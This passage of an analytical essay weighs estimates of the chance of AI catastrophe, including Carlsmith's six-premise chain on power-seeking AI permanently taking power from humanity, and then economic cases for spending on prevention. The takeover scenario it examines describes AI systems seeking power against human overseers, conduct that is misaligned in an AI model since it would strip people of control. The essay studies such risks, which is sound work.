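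Some surveys don't ask for a probability, since respondents may not have one in mind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a 2026 survey of 111 people who work in national security, let respondents set their own limit for a tolerable chance of AI catastrophe, and 61% put the chance at or above their limit. A government can learn more about respondents' attitudes from this comparison than from a bare percentage, though their limits may be as arbitrary as their estimates.

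Estimates from well-known individuals come with the least explanation. Scribner lists 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun says only that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds about 50%, with no deadline, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams assumes that governments pass no regulation and nobody coordinates a slowdown, so the 70% is closer to a warning about one policy than a forecast, and averaging it with the other estimates would make no sense.

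### Whether AI models are independent witnesses

Forecasts from AI models look like a way to avoid human bias. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the Institute's forecasting benchmark, which consists of questions whose answers eventually become known. A model can also repeat a forecast every day, so the dashboard can show how new events or capabilities change it. The four models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42 under the assumption that AI would improve faster over the next six months than each model had forecast.

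The models' estimates for 2050 differed, though, ranging from 1.5% for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. All four models were probably trained on many of the same human arguments.

The middle 90% of Kauk's 241 models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the middle 90% of the AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70%. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that the models' answers probably reflect an average of what people have written and are unlikely to be independent judgements.

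Two of his findings are harder to explain as simple copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures, from 7% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave nearly the same best guess but a higher upper end to their range. These patterns could mean that more capable models assess the danger more accurately, or equally that their answers reflect more of the literature on AI risk, much of it written by worried people. Kauk's data cannot separate the two explanations.

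He also asked each model to choose the most likely cause from four options. The models chose loss of control over AI in 88% of answers and competitive pressure in 10%, and almost none chose malicious use. These answers reflect which scenarios people write about most, more than how likely each cause is. If they were accurate, nearly all the risk would be accidental.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith showed how he reached his estimate, which makes it easier to criticise. He asked whether AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070 because of problems with their objectives. Unlike the surveys, this question specifies one kind of accident. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks such as research and persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand how power would help them.

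He divided the route to catastrophe into six premises and estimated each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
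| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his premises yields about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising only the third and fifth premises from 40% to 56% would be enough to double the original product to 10%. If each of the first five probabilities were ten percentage points lower, the result would be 1.8%; if each were ten points higher, it would be 12%.

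A chain like this can give too high a probability if it leaves out a condition. Suppose Carlsmith estimated the fifth premise without considering that other AI systems working for people might defeat the ones seeking power. If there were an even chance of that, the true overall probability would be half as large, about 2.6%. People who find a story vivid often fail to notice how many other things must happen for it to come true.

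Leaving out a route to catastrophe makes an estimate too low. Carlsmith's chain does not include a war that starts from a false alarm, or an economy that gradually stops serving people even though every machine obeys its owner. If all such routes together had an independent 5% chance of ending in a permanent catastrophe, the total would rise from his 5% to nearly 10%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also give too low an estimate when the steps are correlated, and this error is the hardest to spot. Suppose two kinds of world are equally likely. In one, AI is hard to control and each of four steps towards catastrophe has an 80% chance. In the other, AI is easy to control and each step has a 20% chance. Each step's average chance is 50%, and multiplying four of these gives 6.25%. But all four steps happen 41% of the time in the first world and 0.16% of the time in the second,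 so the true chance is the average of the two, about 20.6%.

Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because each of his percentages assumes the earlier premises, but it is hard to apply. To judge the fifth premise, he has to imagine a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, and where control has therefore probably turned out to be harder than expected. Someone who judges the premise from today's world, without making that adjustment, will give too low a figure.

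The estimate also depends on how many steps the analyst chooses. If an analyst splits any event into ten steps and gives each a generous-sounding 80% chance, the overall estimate is only 11%. That low figure comes mostly from the number of steps, so a reader who checked each step separately would find nothing to object to.

### The case against using these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case against such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments using forecasts to justify costly restrictions, though not to people making forecasts. A democratic state owes its citizens reasons for its restrictions, they argue, and an expert's feeling that the risk is about 10% doesn't count as a reason. They also argue that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only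 three ways, and that none of them works for AI existential risk.

One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar events, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from past accidents among drivers in the same city. For AI catastrophe, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with many deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

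Another way is to calculate from an accepted theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can work out from physics how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. They can therefore estimate the chance of an impact that large, even though nobody has ever seen one. With AI, the main unknowns are how technology and governance will develop, and no accepted theory predicts either.

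The remaining reason to trust an estimate is the forecaster's track record. Superforecasters have earned trust on elections and wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scores can't reveal skill at forecasting very rare events. A common measure, the Brier score, penalises a forecaster by the square of the error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million. That overstates the danger 10,000-fold, but when the event fails to happen, as it nearly always will, the penalty is only 0.01², or 0.0001. A correct forecast of 50% on a coin toss receives a penalty of 0.25, which is 2,500 times as large.

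Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better, or a hundred million using the logarithmic score, and nobody will ever make that many.

They also think the errors tend to make the estimates too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The tournament offers some support for this. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, as one would expect if general temperament explained part of their answers.

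Their claim about scoring rules is weaker. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% and turns out wrong receives an infinite penalty, so they argue that an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of the range. A forecaster who gives equal weight to 1% and one in a million should report the average, about 0.5%. That is near the high end, but it is also the correct probability for someone with those beliefs, so the rule does not inflate the estimate.

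Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind superforecasting, tests forecasts by defining the event exactly, setting a deadline and waiting. This method is of little use for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check the result. Harford also suspects that people often exchange p(doom) figures as small talk, or to attract attention and build a reputation. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and then said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate.

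Harford's best point is that an accurate forecast can still leave out what a decision-maker needs to know. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even a perfect forecast might have failed the company, because it didn't cover whether people would do their computing on mainframes or laptops. Similarly, a government that knew the chance of catastrophe was exactly 10% would not know whether to spend its effort on test security, on military software or on keeping people who can run a hospital by hand.

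### What can be tested

One reply is that the unreliability of risk estimates also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A commenter under their essay asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. They would answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This is a reasonable rule for laws, but it doesn't reduce the danger. A government that does nothing is still betting that the chance of catastrophe is low. Whether it can choose sensibly without any probability is a question for decision theory.

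Forecasters can also be tested on events that happen sooner. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that both easily beat educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

This removes one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower figures. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that anyone who must use these numbers should use those of the forecasting experts, because past research found that subject experts predict less well. On these questions the subject experts did no worse, but that doesn't mean they are right about extinction. The original report on the tournament found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-range indicators between the forecasters most and least worried about AI. If both groups make the same predictions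 for the next few years, we can't use the results to tell which group is right about the next eighty years.

The direction of the error that both kinds of forecaster shared is more informative. If they expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and they believe rapid progress makes catastrophe several times more likely, then to be consistent, most of them should have raised their estimates since 2022, though we can't infer by how much.

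Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which three-quarters of respondents gave a chance of over 10% that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Their median near-term forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, which counts against dismissing them as people who exaggerate everything about AI. They could still be wrong about the chance of catastrophe, even if they are right about how fast AI will progress.

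Smaller disasters could eventually provide the missing reference class. The dashboard also has AI models forecast incidents at lower thresholds, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and Harford thinks people may be able to learn something about larger losses from observable ones. The expert panel gives even odds that the smaller event in the table, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035, which puts the chance by 2035 at roughly 31%. If nothing like it has happened by then, the forecasts will look somewhat too pessimistic, but that would not refute a 31% forecast.

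Counting small asteroid impacts helps estimate how often large ones happen because both obey the same physics. Ordinary AI failures may similarly help estimate the odds of a catastrophe if it is a cascade, a bigger version of an outage that has happened many times. They would be a much poorer guide to the odds of a system behaving well until it is too powerful to stop, because there would be no smaller examples of that danger to count.

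### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, explains why nobody should take a very small risk estimate at face value. The argument behind the estimate may contain a mistake, and the chance of a mistake may be much larger than the estimated risk. This applies to people who believe they have an argument proving that the chance of an AI catastrophe is tiny, perhaps one in a million or less.

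Let X be the disaster and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". The first term is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the same product for the case where the argument is flawed. A scientist who reports only P(X|A) leaves out the second term.

Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes particles together at very high energies. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that could swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth with even greater energy for billions of years, producing as many collisions as about a million such experiments, without destroying it.

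Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of disaster is one in a billion if the physicists' argument is sound and one in a thousand if it is flawed.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

Even if only one argument in 10,000 of this quality contains a serious flaw, the overall chance is about 100 times the claimed one. Ord and his colleagues used journal retraction rates as a rough guide, which suggests that science goes wrong far more often than one time in a billion. Physicists with excellent theories have made consequential mistakes. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo test to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed would not contribute to the explosion did, and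 the fallout reached inhabited islands.

None of this shows that the collider was dangerous. The one in a thousand figure could be far too high, since most flawed arguments for safety concern things that are safe anyway, and an error in the argument doesn't make them dangerous. The collider's safe operation since then doesn't settle the matter, because we would expect it whether the risk had been one in a billion or one in ten million.

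Adding a second argument helps much more than refining the first. Critics had noticed that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. Physicists answered that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones, and these stars have survived for billions of years. If each argument had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be one in 100 million, and the overall chance of catastrophe would return to about one in a billion. The benefit shrinks if both arguments depend on the same mistaken assumption.

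The formula affects both very low and very high estimates of AI risk. The person who multiplied three steps of 1% each got a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. If there is a 5% chance that this reasoning is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is about one in 2,000, some 500 times higher. Yampolskiy's 99.99% falls to about 90% if there is a 10% chance that his reasoning is flawed and a 5% chance of doom if it is. Estimates in the middle change little. Carlsmith's 5.1% would fall to 4.2% if his chain of reasoning had a 30% chance of being flawed and the true figure in that case were 2%.

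This gives premise 5 some support, because it makes "negligible" hard to defend with a single argument. It doesn't establish the probability, because P(X|not A) is another judgement with no reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly point out that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong. For the collider, physicists could check their reasoning against stars that had already survived the same hazard. No comparable check is available to someone who calls the risk from AI negligible or to someone who calls doom nearly certain.

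## What cost-benefit analysis says about spending on prevention

Premise 6 is that the loss from an AI catastrophe would be so large that even a small probability of one justifies costly prevention. Governments already weigh small chances of death against money. A transport department considering a crash barrier estimates how many deaths it would prevent, multiplies that number by a set sum per death, and compares the result with the cost of the barrier. Several economists have applied the same method to AI.

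### The price of a small risk

That sum of money is the value of a statistical life, which governments derive from what people pay to reduce small risks. Suppose workers accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year for an extra $1,000 in annual pay. Among 10,000 such workers, the added risk will kill about one each year, and together they receive an extra $10 million, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure describes how people trade money against small changes in risk, not the price at which any worker has agreed to die. Shulman and Thornley report in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies rely mainly on wages, while European ones tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

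In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values a life at a round $10 million. At that value, a typical American should be willing to pay 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to remove a 1% risk of death. That is more than a year's US output per head, which is about $85,000, but it protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of output per head.

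Jones compares this with Covid. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he concedes there is little sign that 4% was the right amount. The comparison also leaves out how much the measures reduce the risk, which matters more for AI. People who stayed at home in 2020 could be fairly sure that this reduced their risk. The $100,000 is the value of removing a 1% risk entirely, and no available AI programme does that. A programme is worth less if it removes less of the risk, so one that removed a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 a head.

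### Jones's model

To find the best amount to spend, Jones imagines a typical person who divides her income between consumption and prevention for a period of ten years. At the end of it there is a single chance that everyone dies, and the more people have spent on prevention, the smaller that chance is. If they survive, they enjoy the rest of their lives. She should keep spending until the next dollar would cost her as much in lost consumption as it gained her in expected life. This gives the condition:

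s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on prevention. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of annual consumption per person. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth roughly 180 years of consumption.

Jones's rough calculation assumes a very low effectiveness of 0.01, meaning that doubling the prevention budget would cut a 1% risk only to about 0.993%. This gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile. *Future-proofing*, a DT Next newspaper article on his research, puts 1% of US GDP at about $300 billion.

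The full model requires more detailed assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's output would remove half of that half, lowering the risk to 0.75%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
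| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's output removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

The best share to spend on prevention is lower than the baseline when prevention works badly, because the money achieves too little. It is also lower when prevention works very well, because a smaller budget achieves most of the possible reduction in risk.

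Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the simulations. This happens when the risk is low and spending is ineffective. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best amount is also zero if spending is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline, or if the risk is 0.1%.

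### Whether the largest figures add up

The baseline result conflicts with the $100,000 figure that started the argument. Spending 15.8% of output every year for ten years costs each person about 1.6 years' output, or $134,000. According to Jones, this would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction of 0.33 percentage points is worth $33,000, a quarter of the cost. Jones also estimates that people would pay at most 60% of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk, but in his baseline they pay more than twice that to remove two-thirds of it.

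The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending against ten years of income, so it counts a decade of sacrifice as one year. Correcting this divides the right-hand side of the condition by ten. The best amount to spend is then zero in the baseline, and would be zero in many more of the simulations. The rough result of 1.8% becomes 1.8% of a single year's output, spread over the decade, which is still a large sum at about $54 billion a year.

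Simple arithmetic gives the break-even point without a model. Spending 1% of output for ten years costs about $8,500 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, the spending breaks even when it lowers everyone's risk of death by 0.085 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.915%. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of his scenarios. With a starting risk of 1%, that depends on whether $3 trillion would remove about a twelfth of the risk.

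Nobody knows whether spending on prevention would reduce the risk. The value of a statistical life rests on decades of wage studies, and official figures for it vary by a factor of less than three. Estimates of the risk vary much more, but many people have made them. Jones has no data on effectiveness, so his simulations let the share of removable risk that spending a year's output would remove take any value from 0% to 99% with equal probability. His average spending figure of 8.1% therefore partly reflects the ranges he chose. When he raised the top of the range for risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

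His range for effectiveness also excludes the possibility that spending increases the risk. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post whose title means that spending should be over a thousand times higher, asked how much each dollar was supposed to reduce the risk. The commenter added that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of increasing it.

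### A case that counts only people alive now

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimate the cost of specific measures rather than use a general formula. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, whether from AI, nuclear war or engineered pandemics. They combine Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. This gives a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade. Since such an event would kill at least five in nine people, each American would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

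Shulman and Thornley may overstate the expected deaths from AI, because they treat Ord's entire 10% estimate of existential catastrophe as a risk of mass death. His estimate also includes outcomes in which humanity permanently loses control but most people survive.

They expect their measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. The items they price come to about $320 billion.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
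|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic defences from the US government's 2023 budget plan | $176 billion |
| A network that checks waste water and waterways for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| Enforcing the treaty against biological weapons | $0.8 billion |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

They judge that the whole package would cut the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. They conservatively value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the official range, and discount the benefit at 7% a year as if it all arrived at the end of the decade. The benefit is still worth $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit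 test even if only their lives are counted. With the main official value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

The result again depends on how effective the measures are. To defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that match the evidence about this one, and suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. This restates the claim but adds no evidence for it. Their assumption takes about 0.055 points off each American's risk of death, because not everyone would die in the catastrophe. In Jones's baseline, the same $400 billion would take off about 0.005 points. At $10 million a life, the package breaks even at 0.012 points, so it is well worth its cost under Shulman and Thornley's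 assumption but not under Jones's. The two assumptions concern different dangers, and neither comes from a measurement.

The package is also a weak guide to AI spending, because more than nine-tenths of the money goes to preventing pandemics. The case for the AI item alone is stronger. With the same cautious valuation, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is 1/700 of the AI risk that Ord's estimate implies for this decade. If we instead take the superforecasters' median of a 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 and spread it evenly over the years, the money would have to remove about 2% of the decade's risk. Premise 6 is therefore much easier to defend for spending billions of dollars than for spending trillions.

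### Why they leave future generations out

Many people who want more spending on these risks are longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future. They often argue that extinction would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley think this argument should not guide a democracy, because if the loss of those lives outweighs almost everything else, a government should impose extreme costs on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. It could pay researchers large salaries to stop working on any technology that posed even a slight danger, or build underground colonies whose residents never left. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think they would be entitled to.

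They also argue that spending more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies would add little, because the best measures come first and each one leaves less risk for the next to remove. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but whichever came second would cut it by only a quarter of a point.

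Some measures, such as well-stocked refuges, would help humanity recover from a catastrophe without saving many people now alive. Shulman and Thornley would fund these only as far as citizens were willing to pay for them out of moral concern. Even $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion. Citizens' willingness to pay is a sensible limit on what a government may do in their name, though a longtermist could object that it leaves people not yet born, who have the most at stake, dependent on voters' generosity.

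### More than one catastrophe to prevent

If AI justifies a large budget, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change may each justify one too. The usual rule is to fund every project whose benefits exceed its costs. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that this rule fails when the projects are large compared with the economy.

In their simplest example, two catastrophes will happen unless people prevent them, and each would halve future consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Consumption starts at 1, and people mind a loss more the poorer they are. Their dissatisfaction is 1 divided by consumption today, plus 1 divided by consumption later, so a lower total is better.

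| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | 5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | 4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | 4.73 |

People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption to prevent either one of two catastrophes, so preventing each passes the usual cost-benefit test if it costs 35%. But they do best by preventing only one. Paying for the first makes them poorer, so paying for the second would hurt them more than preventing that catastrophe would help. For the same reason, they would give up at most 60% to prevent both, rather than 80%.

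Martin and Pindyck then apply the method to seven real dangers, including a severe epidemic, nuclear terrorism and a climate catastrophe, but not AI. They call their figures rough. Preventing each danger passes the usual cost-benefit test, yet it is best to prevent only some of the seven, and which ones depends on how strongly people dislike large losses. If the dislike is moderate, it is best to prevent all except the climate catastrophe and earthquakes. If it is stronger, it is best to prevent all except bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

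This is a serious problem for proposals to spend 15.8% of GDP on preventing an AI catastrophe, because spending similar sums on pandemics and nuclear war would soon leave people with little to live on. It hardly affects Shulman and Thornley's package, which costs about 0.13% of US GDP a year. Martin and Pindyck accept that the usual cost-benefit rule works when projects are small and there aren't too many of them.

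They also find that one danger can make it more valuable to prevent another. In the example, people would pay 33% to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only one, but 40% if they also faced a second, since the second would leave them poorer and less able to bear the first. When the danger is extinction, a second threat can instead make preventing the first less valuable. Surviving AI is worth about 10% less if there is a 10% chance that a pandemic will kill everyone soon afterwards.

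### The lives that AI might save

Prevention that delays or stops AI also delays or gives up its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates the highest risk of extinction that people should accept in return for those benefits. He supposes that AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone.

The answer depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. It also depends on whether AI halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200.

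| Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | Highest acceptable risk if AI only raises incomes | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 57.2% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones notes that economists usually prefer values like those in the last two rows. With those values, income alone justifies only a small risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from more money. Even infinite income would raise the justifiable risk of 4.9% only to 7.1%.

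Longer lives make a much larger difference because the gain and the risk are both measured in years of life. Someone who cared only about her expected number of years would accept up to a 50% risk of immediate death to double them from 100 to 200. The model gives less weight to later years, which lowers that figure to 25%, and the extra income accounts for the rest of the risk people would accept.

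This is consistent with Jones's later paper. A patient might accept an operation with a 5% risk of death because it could add decades to her life, and still pay a great deal for a surgeon who could reduce it to 3%. *The A.I. Dilemma* compares using AI with never using it, and Jones points out that it may be better to wait until safety work has lowered the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) use their own model and reach a more cautious result. They find that very large spending on safety is justified, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

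AI's benefits also look smaller if the economy would grow without it. Houlden (2024) extends *The A.I. Dilemma* by assuming that growth would continue at 2% a year without AI. In one case this shortens the best time to run a risky AI from 37 years to 15, and in another it makes the AI not worth starting. Houlden also examines a six-month pause that makes AI 5% or 10% less dangerous. In most cases the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays the benefits. It helps only when extra income keeps much of its value as people get richer, and either the future counts heavily or the pause reduces the danger by 10%.

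The philosopher Nick Bostrom presents the strongest argument against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years, whereas the average person now has 40 years left. Launching it would therefore increase people's expected years of life as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each person's life, the limit would be 33%.

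These limits apply to a choice between launching at once and never launching. When Bostrom includes the option of waiting while safety improves, many of his cases favour a pause of months or a few years, especially just after developers have built the system and can study it directly. He adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's figure for daily deaths comes to 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence ended all those deaths as soon as it arrived, a one-year delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to prevent more deaths than it caused. If superintelligence prevented only a tenth of them in its first years, the threshold would be 0.075 points. The second assumption is closer to how medicine works, because new treatments need trials, factories and doctors. Bostrom similarly doubts that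 systems just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly.

His argument counts only people alive today, and he accepts that their interests differ. Old or ill people should prefer an earlier launch, since they may not survive a delay. But in *Full speed ahead*, the statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, calls the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom).

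The harm from delay is a good reason to be careful with pauses and bans, but it is little reason to oppose paying for research, better test security or independent inspection, as long as these do not slow the technology. A government could accept everything Bostrom says about mortality and still fund Shulman and Thornley's AI measures.

### When everyone would die at once

All these calculations treat a 1% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a random 1% of people, because each person's risk is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people feel the two are different and would be more cautious about extinction. The arithmetic behind Bostrom's 97% limit shows why, since it would also justify killing 97% of humanity, chosen by lottery, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Almost nobody would approve, even though each person's remaining life expectancy before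 the lottery would rise from 40 years to 42.

A price based on small risks also may not apply to large ones. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a 1-in-10,000 risk of death may not accept $100,000 for a 1-in-100 risk, and no sum would persuade most people to accept certain death. When people pay to reduce a risk instead of being paid to take one, their wealth limits the amount. Few could pay $10 million to avoid certain death, however much they wanted to live. A 1% risk is already well outside the range in which anyone has measured the usual price.

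In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) looks at what governments have paid to prevent extinction. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent at most about $3 billion on asteroid defence, and that this has lowered the chance of an asteroid destroying the country's population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure she takes from Jones for comparison.

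Spending on prevention may be low because people mind extinction less than the sum of its individual deaths. Or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, in which case the low spending is a mistake rather than a measure of what they value. Chevalier does not choose between these explanations, but she reports that 60% of Americans in a 2023 survey wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, which fits the second better.

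She also points out that a country cannot keep the benefits of preventing extinction for itself. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the United States paid to make AI safer, 96% of the people it protected would live elsewhere, and their governments would have less reason to pay. Shulman and Thornley see this as an opportunity. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail their cautious test for the United States alone, but it could pass easily if several countries shared the cost.

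## Very small probabilities and very large losses

Cost-benefit analysis supports spending on AI safety when the chance of catastrophe is around 1% and the spending would noticeably reduce it. Some people read premise 6 as the stronger claim that a catastrophe would be so bad that preventing it is worth the cost, however unlikely it is. Defending that version means multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a sensible way to decide.

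### The argument from future lives

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the biggest difference was between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors' descendants could live on Earth for another billion years.

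In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom calculates that if Earth can support a billion people at any one time for a billion years, there could be 10¹⁸ more years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about 100 years each. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

He also considers a future in which computers run human minds throughout the reachable universe, which gives at least 10⁵² lives. Even if this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by 1 in 10²⁰ would save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. (Bostrom's own figure works out at 10²⁰, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) One might therefore argue, he writes, that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk has a higher expected value than saving a billion people for certain.

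The calculation counts a life that might exist in a million years as equal to a life today. Someone who thinks that failing to create a happy person harms nobody can reject the calculation from the start. Bostrom himself offers only a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepts that there are moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe.

### Pascal's mugging

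Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described where multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses can lead in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. The stranger can name such a number in a few symbols, so the stakes can grow much faster than the threat's credibility falls.

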